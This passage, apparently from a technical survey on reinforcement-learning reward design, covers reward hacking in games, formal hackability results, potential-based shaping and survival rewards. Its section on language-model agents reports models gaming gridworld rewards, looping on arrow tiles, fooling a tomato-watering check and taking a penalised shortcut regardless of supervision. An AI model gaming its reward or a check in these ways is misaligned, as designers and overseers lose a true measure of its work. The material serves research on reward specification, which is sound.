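As in CoastRunners, the formula is harmless in another setting. Marines don't regain health, so the total damage that agents can deal to them is fixed, and agents can deal all of it only by killing every enemy. Testing the reward on Marines would therefore not have revealed the flaw.

### Watching the water in Pokémon Red

Peter Whidden, a co-author of the Pokémon Red study by Pleines and colleagues, had earlier trained his own agent on the game. He wanted it to explore, so he rewarded it for seeing new things. Dharna and colleagues quote his description of the reward, which worked in this order:

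1. After each step, the program shrank the current screen to a small image.
2. It compared the image with a stored collection of earlier ones.
3. If no stored image was close enough, by a fixed threshold, the agent got a reward and the new image joined the collection.

According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, Whidden ran 40 copies of the game at once, each for two hours of game time.

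At first the reward worked well. Little moves in the starting room, so the agent soon ran out of new images there and learned to leave. Outside, it stopped at a spot in the starting town with animated water and flowers and people walking about. Each combination of these made a slightly different image. For example, three people who can each stand in 10 places make 1,000 combinations, even if the water and flowers stay still. Staying there earned a steady reward with much less effort than walking to the next town.

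Whidden raised the threshold so that an image had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The animations no longer earned repeated rewards, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. But if the threshold is too high, two rooms that look alike count as one, and the agent earns nothing for finding the second.

The case also shows a weakness in capping rewards. Each stored image earned the agent a reward only once, but the town could produce so many images that this cap hardly mattered. Pleines and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding new map coordinates, because there are only so many coordinates and an agent has to walk to reach them.

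Researchers call this kind of trap the *noisy TV problem*, after an imagined agent that never leaves a television showing random static. Dharna and colleagues attribute it to the combination of a reward for novelty, a game with random animations, and an agent that observes raw pixels. They add that an agent with more abstract observations might find a more abstract kind of noise instead.

The lesson from all three games is that designers have to recheck a reward function whenever the map, the opponents or the rules change, because the most an agent can earn from an event depends on how quickly that event can recur in the game. Designers can also fix an exploit by changing either the reward or the game. CoastRunners would have been a reasonable training game if its targets had never come back, and Whidden could have switched off the animations.

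### When a proxy can be called safe

Whidden and the StarCraft team repaired their rewards after watching agents exploit them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could know beforehand that a proxy is safe. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

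That is, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks one clean room above two, even though it gives nothing for the kitchen. Small differences in value can also determine whether a proxy is hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks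 the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen.

So far the robot has only eight choices, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a nontrivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. But most learning agents choose their actions by probabilities, which gives them infinitely many policies, and the result for that case is much less encouraging.

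A proxy that correctly ranks three ways of playing a game can still be hackable if an agent can choose among them at random. Suppose their true returns are 10, 5 and 0, and their proxy returns are 10, 8 and 0. A policy that plays the best way in 70% of games and the worst way in the other 30% has an expected return of 7 by either measure. An agent that switches from this mixture to the middle way raises its proxy return from 7 to 8, while its true return falls from 7 to 5.

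The general theorem covers the set of all randomised policies. Within that set, if the true reward is not constant, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same return, in which case the agent can learn nothing from it.

When two reward functions weigh events even slightly differently, some change of policy will raise one and lower the other. Suppose the aim is a + 0.1·b, where a and b count two events, and the proxy counts only a. A policy that averages 0.05 more of a and 1 less of b scores 0.05 higher on the proxy and 0.05 lower on the aim. Such a change always exists because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and randomised policies can vary by tiny amounts in every direction. This remains true when considering only policies that are close to the best,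 or only policies that are almost free of randomness.

The theorem counts a proxy as hackable even if the only harm is a loss of a thousandth of a point, or if the two policies it misranks would never come up in training. Skalse and colleagues call this definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The result also covers only games with finitely many states, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A designer therefore can't use it to predict whether a particular reward will fail. It does show that a designer can't leave a few details out of a reward function and prove that the rest is safe for every policy. A designer can still limit which policies the agent may use, limit how hard it optimises, or test the finished agent. Another option is a proxy that ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, which is possible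 when the designer can write the true reward down. The next section gives a formula for building one that also removes loops.

### What happens as agents get more capable

A flawed proxy can look fine for a long time because the agent is too weak to find the flaw. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with nine flawed proxies in four simulated tasks: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes and measured the true reward separately. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

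With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, the fall was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In the clearest example, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the agent controls some of the cars. The aim is to keep the average journey time short, but the proxy is average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their own cars on the slip road and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, even though the stopped cars made no progress.

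The kind of flaw in a proxy seems to have affected whether it failed. True reward fell in one of the four cases where the proxy measured the right quantities but weighted them wrongly, and in three of the four where it used a different quantity, such as speed in place of journey time, or left one out. The ninth proxy, which measured speed only near the merge, also failed. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a designer should worry more about what a reward measures than about its exact weights.

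The evidence for sudden changes comes from outside games. In Riverraid, where the player flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies, neither proxy reward produced a sudden change. One proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so proxy and score rose together. Some agents collected the survival reward by exploiting a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

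The other Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. Network size made no difference with this proxy. The true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued, so a designer who checked the agent early would have approved the reward function.

Measuring the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have given much warning either. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 episodes and found it clearly positive in most cases, including some where the agent went on to exploit the proxy. The correlation was also higher early in training than late. An automatic alarm that compared the agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent was unreliable, since each version they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

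### Language models in small test worlds

The agents in these experiments began with random behaviour. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about games and about what people want from them, so it might be expected to see that circling is pointless. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this on the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of tiny puzzles played on a grid, which they turned into text. Each puzzle of the kind relevant here has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. Three of them bear most closely on hand-built rewards:

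- In Boat Race, modelled on the CoastRunners problem, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the aim is to complete laps.
- In Absent Supervisor, a short cut carries a penalty that applies only while a supervisor is watching. The aim is to avoid the short cut at all times.
- In Tomato Watering, the aim is to water plants, but a bucket makes all the plants look watered to the agent.

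Four models played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps each, without special training. The prompt showed the grid and the available actions but did not explain the goal or the reward. The table gives average observed reward first, then hidden reward. In Boat Race the two rewards use different scales, so only comparisons between models are meaningful.

| Model | Boat Race | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering |
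|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 / −14.0 | 14.8 / 0.4 | 10.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 / 12.7 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 13.3 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 / −9.1 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 / 48.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

In one Boat Race episode, GPT-5-mini began repeatedly stepping onto and off an arrow tile after step 36. It continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps around the course instead. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

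Some of these results look more like mistakes by players who don't know the rules, though Çağatan and Zhao describe them as specification gaming without any training. GPT-5-mini's looping earned less observed reward than Qwen3-235B-Thinking's laps, so it wasn't a way of getting high reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct lost reward by both measures. Models that ignore the supervisor are not taking advantage of its absence. The tomato results for the two GPT models fit exploitation better, since both models collected three to four times as much observed reward as hidden reward.

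A model can also earn a high reward by misunderstanding the game. In a puzzle about shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden reward for not resisting interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to pick up.

When the prompt asked Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Çağatan and Zhao stress that this is still far below the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without that instruction. But the increase closes more than half the gap between the two models, so unclear instructions explain a large part of the failure.

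Training on the observed reward gives stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, by having each play several episodes from the same start and reinforcing those with higher observed reward. Before training, all four scored badly on both the observed and the hidden reward, with no such gap between the two. After training on Boat Race, all four had settled on stepping back and forth over one arrow tile. The two larger models earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about 0.

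In Absent Supervisor, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 25 on the observed reward and 10 on the hidden one in two of three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 and 25, although its training stopped early for lack of money. The larger model thus did better by the designer's measure, the hidden reward, too, but the gap between the two rewards stayed at about 15. Training also went wrong in a third puzzle, which had no hidden reward and required the agent to cross an island without entering the water. Each step lost the agent 1 point and walking into the water ended the episode, so most of the models learned to head for the water, though one run of the largest model found the real goal.

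Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies:

- Judging individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference.
- A prompt that urged the model to explore delayed the short cut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last 10 steps instead of its last 2 had no effect.
- A small bonus for varied output changed nothing in the puzzles that had gone wrong, and a bonus ten times larger made the models produce nonsense.

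They conclude that the models fail to explore, because a competent model goes straight for the nearest reward and never tries the better policy. That fits the island puzzle, where reaching the goal earns far more than drowning. It explains Boat Race less well, because the trained models earned about 22 by stepping back and forth, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 by driving laps. A model that discovered the laps would have earned only about 2 more by switching.

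## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Half of each circle took it closer to the goal and earned reward, and the other half brought no penalty.

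*Reward shaping* means adding intermediate rewards to help an agent learn a task whose real reward comes rarely or late. The bicycle loop works like the one in CoastRunners, except that the designers of the bicycle task meant the harmful reward only as a hint. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20-by-20 grid, where the agent started in one corner and earned a reward for reaching the opposite one. With an extra reward of 1 for every move right or down, the agent got worse as training went on because it had found a loop.

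### The potential rule

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns a number to every state of the game, called its *potential* and written Φ(s), with higher numbers for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the game's own reward plus

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

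Here γ is the same discount factor as in the return. Adding F leaves the best policies unchanged for any choice of potential and any rules of the game, though a badly chosen potential may slow learning.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Shaping then contributes this much to its return:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

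In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so only the first and last remain. After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) note in *Calculus on MDPs* that in a game that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The shaped reward is therefore unhackable with respect to the original one, in Skalse and colleagues' strict sense.

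### A loop with two states

Take a tiny game with γ = 0.9, two states A and B, and a goal next to B. Reaching the goal pays 3 and ends the game, and nothing else pays. The agent starts in A, can step to B, and from there can either step to the goal or go back. The designer sets Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = 2. The two steps of the loop then pay:

- from A to B: 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8
- from B to A: 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1

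The step back comes one step later, so its reward is discounted to 0.9 × (−1.1) = −0.99, and the agent loses 0.19 on the round trip. If it circles forever, each round loses 0.81 times as much as the one before. The losses add up to 1, which is Φ(A), as follows from the proof.

By contrast, a naive bonus gives 1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back. Each round trip earns 1, so circling for ever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3.

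| Reward | Return for going to the goal | Return for circling | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game's own | 2.7 | 0 | The goal |
| With the naive bonus | 4.6 | 5.3 | Circling |
| With potential-based shaping | 1.7 | −1 | The goal |

Potential-based shaping lowers both returns by exactly 1. (The goal has a potential of 0 here, for a reason given below.)

A penalty of 1 for each step back would remove most of the gain from looping. The agent collects the bonus one step before it takes the penalty, so discounting still leaves it 0.1 per round. OpenAI Five's health term has this form. Multiplying Φ(s′) by γ removes the remaining gain.

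The method would work even if the round trip earned a positive sum. With potentials of −2 and −1, a round trip would earn 0.38, and circling forever would earn 2. But shaping would also add exactly 2 to the total reward for going to the goal, so the agent would still have no reason to circle.

### Why no other bonus is safe in every game

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any shaping reward without this form, there is some game in which adding it changes which policy is best.

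A shaping reward can leave the best policy unchanged in every game only if it adds up to the same total along all routes from a given state. Suppose it adds 3 along one route from a state and 2 along another. In a game where the original reward totals 10 on the first route and 10.5 on the second, the second route is better. With shaping, the totals become 13 and 12.5, so the agent takes the first.

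Suppose they do, and define Φ(s) as minus that total. The total from s equals the shaping reward for the first step plus γ times the total from the next state, so

−Φ(s) = F(s, s′) − γ·Φ(s′)

which rearranges to the formula of Ng and colleagues. Any shaping reward that is safe in every game must therefore be potential-based.

The words "in every game" matter because a designer usually has one game in mind. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping remains the only safe additive reward even when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible. A designer with full knowledge of a single game has more options, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

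A naive bonus sometimes does little harm. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried one on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, giving the agent extra reward for pushing the cart towards the side the pole was leaning to. The bonus did much less harm than on the grid because the aim was to keep going as long as possible, and an agent that loops to collect the bonus also keeps going. Even so, an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would have earned no bonus.

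### Games that end

In a game that ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, and the agent's actions affect which state comes last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The reward is 0 for entering the first and 100 for entering the second, but the designer has given them potentials of 1,000 and 10. If the agent comes from a state with potential 0 and γ is 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent wrongly prefers the first. The same happens for any γ above about 0.1.

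The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state ends the episode. The last step then cancels whatever the agent had gained from shaping. Suppose a NetHack designer uses the dungeon level as the potential, with γ = 1 to keep the numbers simple. An agent that descends from level 1 to level 5 gains 4 on the way and loses 5 when it dies there, for a total of −1. An agent that dies on level 1 also gets −1, so rushing a weak character down the stairs doesn't increase the total shaping reward.

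A program that cuts episodes off after a fixed number of steps has to follow the same rule. The state at the cut-off counts as final for that episode but keeps its usual potential in all others. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had earlier suggested, doesn't work because the states just before the end can have different potentials too.

The same reasoning shows when a constant reward per step is harmless. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1). In an endless game, this leaves the best policy unchanged. If the game can end, the final state needs a potential of zero. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't meet this condition, so it can change how long the best policy tries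 to play.

### Several players

With several learning players there may be no single best policy, because each player's best policy depends on the others' policies. Researchers instead look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, even if each player has a different potential. They also proved that any other additive shaping can change the equilibria in some game.

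Final states need a potential of zero here too, as Grześ shows with a two-player game. The first player chooses between a safe branch, where the reward is always 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the players get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. No equilibrium ends at −10, because the first player could switch to the safe branch. But if the designer puts a large enough potential on that ending, the players gain by going there, which creates a new equilibrium.

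The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will learn. The outcomes worth 9 and 10 are both equilibria of this game, and a potential that favors the safe branch early in training could lead the players to learn the one worth 9.

### Choosing a potential

Ng and colleagues proposed potentials based on distance and on subgoals. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on their paper, describes the tests. In the first test, an agent crossed a grid, receiving a reward of −1 per step, and each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward over the remaining steps.

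In the second test, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

Φ = −t·(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. It rises from −0.9t with no flags to −0.1t with all four. The 0.5 presumably reflects that the agent is, on average, halfway to its next flag.

Both formulas approximate the ideal potential, which is the return that the best policy would earn from each state. With this potential, the best action has an expected shaped reward of 0 and any worse action has a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead.

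If a game gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the ideal potential is the chance of winning with best play. Nobody knows this number for NetHack, but a designer can estimate it. BALROG's progress measure, which is based on records of human games, is one estimate, though a designer who used it as a potential would need a separate measure to track progress independently. This estimate would be too high for a weak character that had hurried downstairs. The error would mislead the agent, but when the character died, a negative shaping reward at the last step would cancel the earlier shaping reward.

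Many of the event rewards from earlier sections can be rewritten as potentials. For the healing reward in Pokémon Red, the potential would be 2.5 times each Pokémon's health fraction, summed over the party. Losing health would then subtract about as much reward as healing adds, which removes the Bulbasaur loop. In the StarCraft battles, the potential would be the negative of the enemies' remaining health and shields, so when a shield regrows, the agent loses the reward it got for shooting it down. A running total, such as the number of monsters killed so far, also works if the program treats it as part of the state. The total never falls during an episode, but the last step subtracts the reward given for it.

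The theorem helps only a designer whose original reward already captures the aim, because potential-based shaping can't correct that reward. If the original reward is CoastRunners' score, circling in the lagoon is still the best policy after any potential-based shaping. Booth and colleagues advise writing one reward function that defines the task and another that helps the algorithm learn. The theorem suits this advice because it guarantees that adding a potential-based second function won't change which policy is best under the first.

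### A hint that fades

The theorem is about the best policy, which a trained agent rarely has. The effect of shaping during training is easiest to see in algorithms that keep a *Q-value*, an estimate of the return that follows each action in each state. After every step, the algorithm corrects this estimate in proportion to the difference between the old estimate and a new one that takes the result of the step into account.

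Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two such learners. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but its Q-values start out higher by Φ(s) in each state s. If r is the game's own reward, the first learner's correction is proportional to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. For the second learner the potentials are already inside the Q-values, and the correction is proportional to

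r + γ·(max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

These are equal, so given the same experience, both learners make the same corrections. Most agents choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state. Adding Φ(s) to all of them doesn't affect the comparison, so the two learners also behave identically.

Potential-based shaping thus amounts to a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects. In a small game, the designer could skip the shaping and write the guess directly into the table of Q-values. A neural network has no such table, so shaping is still useful there.

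In a game like NetHack, if the game rewards only winning and the agent never wins, every episode from the same start therefore has the same return, −Φ(s₀), however deep the agent gets. At first, the potential draws the agent towards promising states. As the agent's estimates become accurate, they reflect that none of those states led to a win, and this effect disappears. An algorithm that compares only whole-episode returns would get no help from the shaping.

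Potential-based shaping can help an agent that would find a win with better-directed exploration, but it can't replace the reward from winning. A plain reward for depth gives the agent a lasting reason to descend, though it carries the risks described earlier. This lasting incentive is probably one reason designers of game agents still use plain shaping so much.

Wiewiora notes that when Q-values start below their true values, the time an agent needs to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the game. If they start too high and the game has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps trying actions whose Q-values it hasn't yet lowered.

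### Getting the size of the hint right

Müller and Kudenko found that even the ideal potential can fail in practice. They used it on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. The agent learned fast when all Q-values started at 0, but when they started at 1 or at −1, it hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps.

The first update to each Q-value causes this. A Q-value that starts at Q₀ rises after the first try only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)·Q₀. With the ideal potential, the shaped reward is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. If Q₀ is 1, even the best action's Q-value falls, so the agent then tries all the others. If Q₀ is −1, the Q-values of some bad actions rise, so the agent repeats them.

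Starting values are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-final state leaves their order unchanged and adds b to the reward for every ordinary step. If the game itself normally pays r per step, the right choice is

b = (1 − γ)·Q₀ − r

If a game gives a reward of −1 per step and Q-values start at 0, b is 1. With γ = 0.95, the designer then lowers the potential of every non-final state by 20.

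They tested the shift on a grid with a limit of 250 steps per episode, using distance to the goal as the potential. When only reaching the goal gave a reward, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 training steps only if the shift matched the starting values. When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift was again the only one that could work, but some runs learned quickly and others not at all. With potentials near −20, the agent gets a shaping reward of about 20 whenever an episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out. Some agents kept returning to the spot where an earlier episode had timed out. The best policy was still the route to the goal, and agents should find it with enough training, but some did not find it within the training budget.

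A second difficulty is that the shaping reward can have the wrong sign for small steps. Suppose γ is 0.99, the potential is 50, and a good move raises it to 50.5. The shaping reward is 0.99 × 50.5 − 50 = −0.005, a small penalty for progress. With negative potentials, a move backwards from −50 to −50.5 earns a reward of 0.005. In both cases a move in the right direction still earns a higher reward than standing still, which is why the theorem holds, but an agent that judges an action by its first result can be misled.

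Müller and Kudenko deal with this by making the potential grow exponentially. They scale the original potential to lie between 0 and 1, then raise 32 to the power of the result to get the new potential. With γ = 0.95, any step that raises the scaled potential by more than about 0.015 then earns a positive shaping reward, wherever the agent is.

They also tested the shift with neural networks on two standard control tasks, averaging ten training runs for each setting. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, each step gives a reward of -1, and the potential was the car's speed. Only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and 1, which cancels the penalty per step, did best. In Cart Pole, a balancing task that gives a reward of 1 per step, shifts of zero or less beat training without shaping, while with positive shifts the agent almost never succeeded.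 The signs agree with the formula in both tasks. However, these are all small problems, and a long game with many kinds of reward has no single usual reward per step to cancel.

### A running robot

In a larger test, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed and direction (*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*). They note that most successful work in robotics has used plain shaping. Their baseline reward covered speed, turning, smoothness and effort. They compared it with two versions that added terms to encourage an upright body, a hip height of 60 centimetres and symmetrical legs. One version added these terms by plain shaping, and the other used them as potentials.

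Each version had ten training runs, and all three reached similar performance. With potentials, the robot learned slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher baseline return, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain marginal. Results with potentials also varied less from run to run, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for plain shaping and 2.0 for no shaping.

The clearer benefit was that the weights mattered less. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With plain shaping, large weights made the robot favor the shaping terms over running. The reward for staying upright did the most harm, since a runner naturally leans and sways. With potential-based shaping, performance hardly changed across the range, which would save a lot of trial and error for a designer who has to guess the weights.

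The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the robot, because the shaping formula and the return used different values of the discount factor γ. Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with discounting in the shaping formula, so they set γ to 1 there but kept it at 0.99 for the return. The results also show how much shaping can affect an agent whose training stops short of the best policy. Robots trained on the baseline reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected this.

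With plain shaping, the robot's body stayed at 59.6 centimetres on average, almost exactly the 60-centimetre target, while with potentials it settled at 63.9. If the target was only a guess to help the robot learn, the second result is better, because the robot was free to find a more suitable height. A designer who needs the robot to run at 60 centimetres has to put that height into the main reward.

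## Rewarding survival

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which behavior the main reward favors, but the designer still has to choose a good main reward. Survival is an appealing choice because most games have some form of death and almost every game program signals when it happens. The designer can therefore use the same rule in many games, without listing events and weighing them against each other. Most other goals also depend on survival. For example, a NetHack player has to stay alive to carry the Amulet to the surface.

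In some games, surviving and playing well are nearly the same thing. In Breakout, a bat-and-ball game, the player loses a life by missing the ball, and anyone who keeps returning it also breaks bricks and scores. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, note that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout. In NetHack, by contrast, the agents that camped on the first level were fairly safe but got no closer to the Amulet.

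### How survival enters the return

A designer can reward the agent for each step it stays alive. In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), for example, a hider receives 0.001 for every frame in which it stays hidden. A designer can also penalize death, as OpenAI Five's reward did with a value of −1, or do both. In *Visual Hide and Seek*, the prey gets a positive reward for surviving and a negative one if the predator catches it.

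Survival can also acquire a value that nobody chose. When an episode ends, the rewards stop, which has the same effect as a reward of zero on every later step. If the agent usually earns something on each step, ending the episode means giving that up. If it usually loses something, ending the episode saves it from further losses. A reward function that pays or charges for ordinary steps therefore also rewards or penalises survival, even if it never mentions death. (Potential-based shaping needs a potential of zero in final states for a related reason.)

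### When staying alive beats winning

Suppose an agent earns 0.1 for each step alive and γ is 0.99. If it lives for ever, its return is

0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.99² × 0.1 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.1 for each step it survives, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Surviving forever is then worth 10. If winning gives a reward of 8 and ends the game, an agent that maximises its return will never win, even when it could win on the next move. The reward for winning has to be above 10, or above 100 if γ is 0.999. A time limit helps only a little, because the best policy is then to collect the step reward and win just before time runs out.

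Staying alive is worth 10 only if the agent never dies. If it dies with probability p on each step, the value is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − p)).

| Chance of dying on each step | Value of staying alive | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 | Winning |
| 1% | 5.0 | Winning |
| 0.25% | 8.0 | About equal |
| 0.1% | 9.1 | Staying alive |
| 0 | 10 | Staying alive |

When an agent is rewarded for survival, it may score highest by winning while it is still unskilled, then score higher by avoiding a win once it has learned to survive. Early tests would not reveal this problem because the agent could not yet survive long enough to benefit from avoiding a win.

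An agent rewarded for survival does whatever keeps the episode going. It may stay in a quiet corner of the map or exploit a bug, like the one that let some Riverraid agents stop their plane while the clock ran. It may also pause the game, as one program did to avoid losing at Tetris.

### When dying beats trying

Designers who want an agent to hurry often penalize each step instead of rewarding survival. For example, an agent might receive a reward of −0.1 for each step, −5 for dying and +10 for reaching a goal that takes 50 steps to reach. An inexperienced agent reaches the goal in one attempt out of ten and otherwise wanders forever.

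- A successful attempt earns 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6.05, for the goal and loses 3.95 for the steps, which leaves 2.1.
- A failed attempt costs 10.
- The average is 0.1 × 2.1 + 0.9 × (−10), or about −8.8.

Dying at once scores −5, so it is the better choice. Trying for 50 steps and then dying is still worse, with an average of −6.1. Trying for as long as it takes becomes better than dying at once only when the agent succeeds in more than about 41% of its attempts, and an agent that has learned to die immediately gets no practice. This may be why language models learned to walk into the water in Çağatan and Zhao's island puzzle.

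The designer could raise the penalty for death above 8.8, but a large penalty can stop the agent from trying anything. Suppose the designer removes the per-step penalty and keeps the penalty for death at 5, in a game where a failed attempt ends in death after 50 steps. With a 10% chance of success, an attempt averages 0.1 × 6.05 − 0.9 × 3.03, or about −2.1, while standing still scores 0. The agent does better by standing still until it can succeed at least a third of the time.

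The penalty per step is often unnecessary because discounting already rewards speed. With γ = 0.99, the discounted reward for reaching the goal is 6.05 after 50 steps and 3.66 after 100. In the first version of the game, where a failed attempt leads to wandering rather than death, removing the penalty raises the average return of an attempt to 0.6, which is higher than the return from dying or standing still.

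### Survival bias in imitation learning

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found an unintended survival reward in a family of methods for imitating an expert. These methods train a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's, and they reward the agent for moves that the classifier rates as likely to be the expert's. If D is the probability that a move came from the expert, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, so the agent gains by prolonging an episode. Another is log D, which is never positive, so the agent loses by prolonging one.

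Kostrikov and colleagues describe a game with two states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With the positive formula, the rewards for these moves are about 0.30 and 0.48, so with γ = 0.99 the expert's return is about 0.77. An agent that goes back once before finishing gets no reward for the backward move but receives the 0.30 again, for a return of about 1.06. The agent therefore gets a higher return than the expert by departing from the expert's route. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this *survival bias* and argues that it persists even with an ideal classifier that rewards only the expert's moves.

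The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with one that gave every move a D of 0.5, so the agent received the same reward on every step and learned nothing about the expert. They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's performance and did better than one trained to copy the expert's moves directly. Staying upright is a large part of the task. By contrast, a robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible failed completely with the positive formula, even with 600 human demonstrations.

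A formula that can give both positive and negative rewards doesn't solve the problem, because early in training the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy moves. Most of the rewards are then negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode early.

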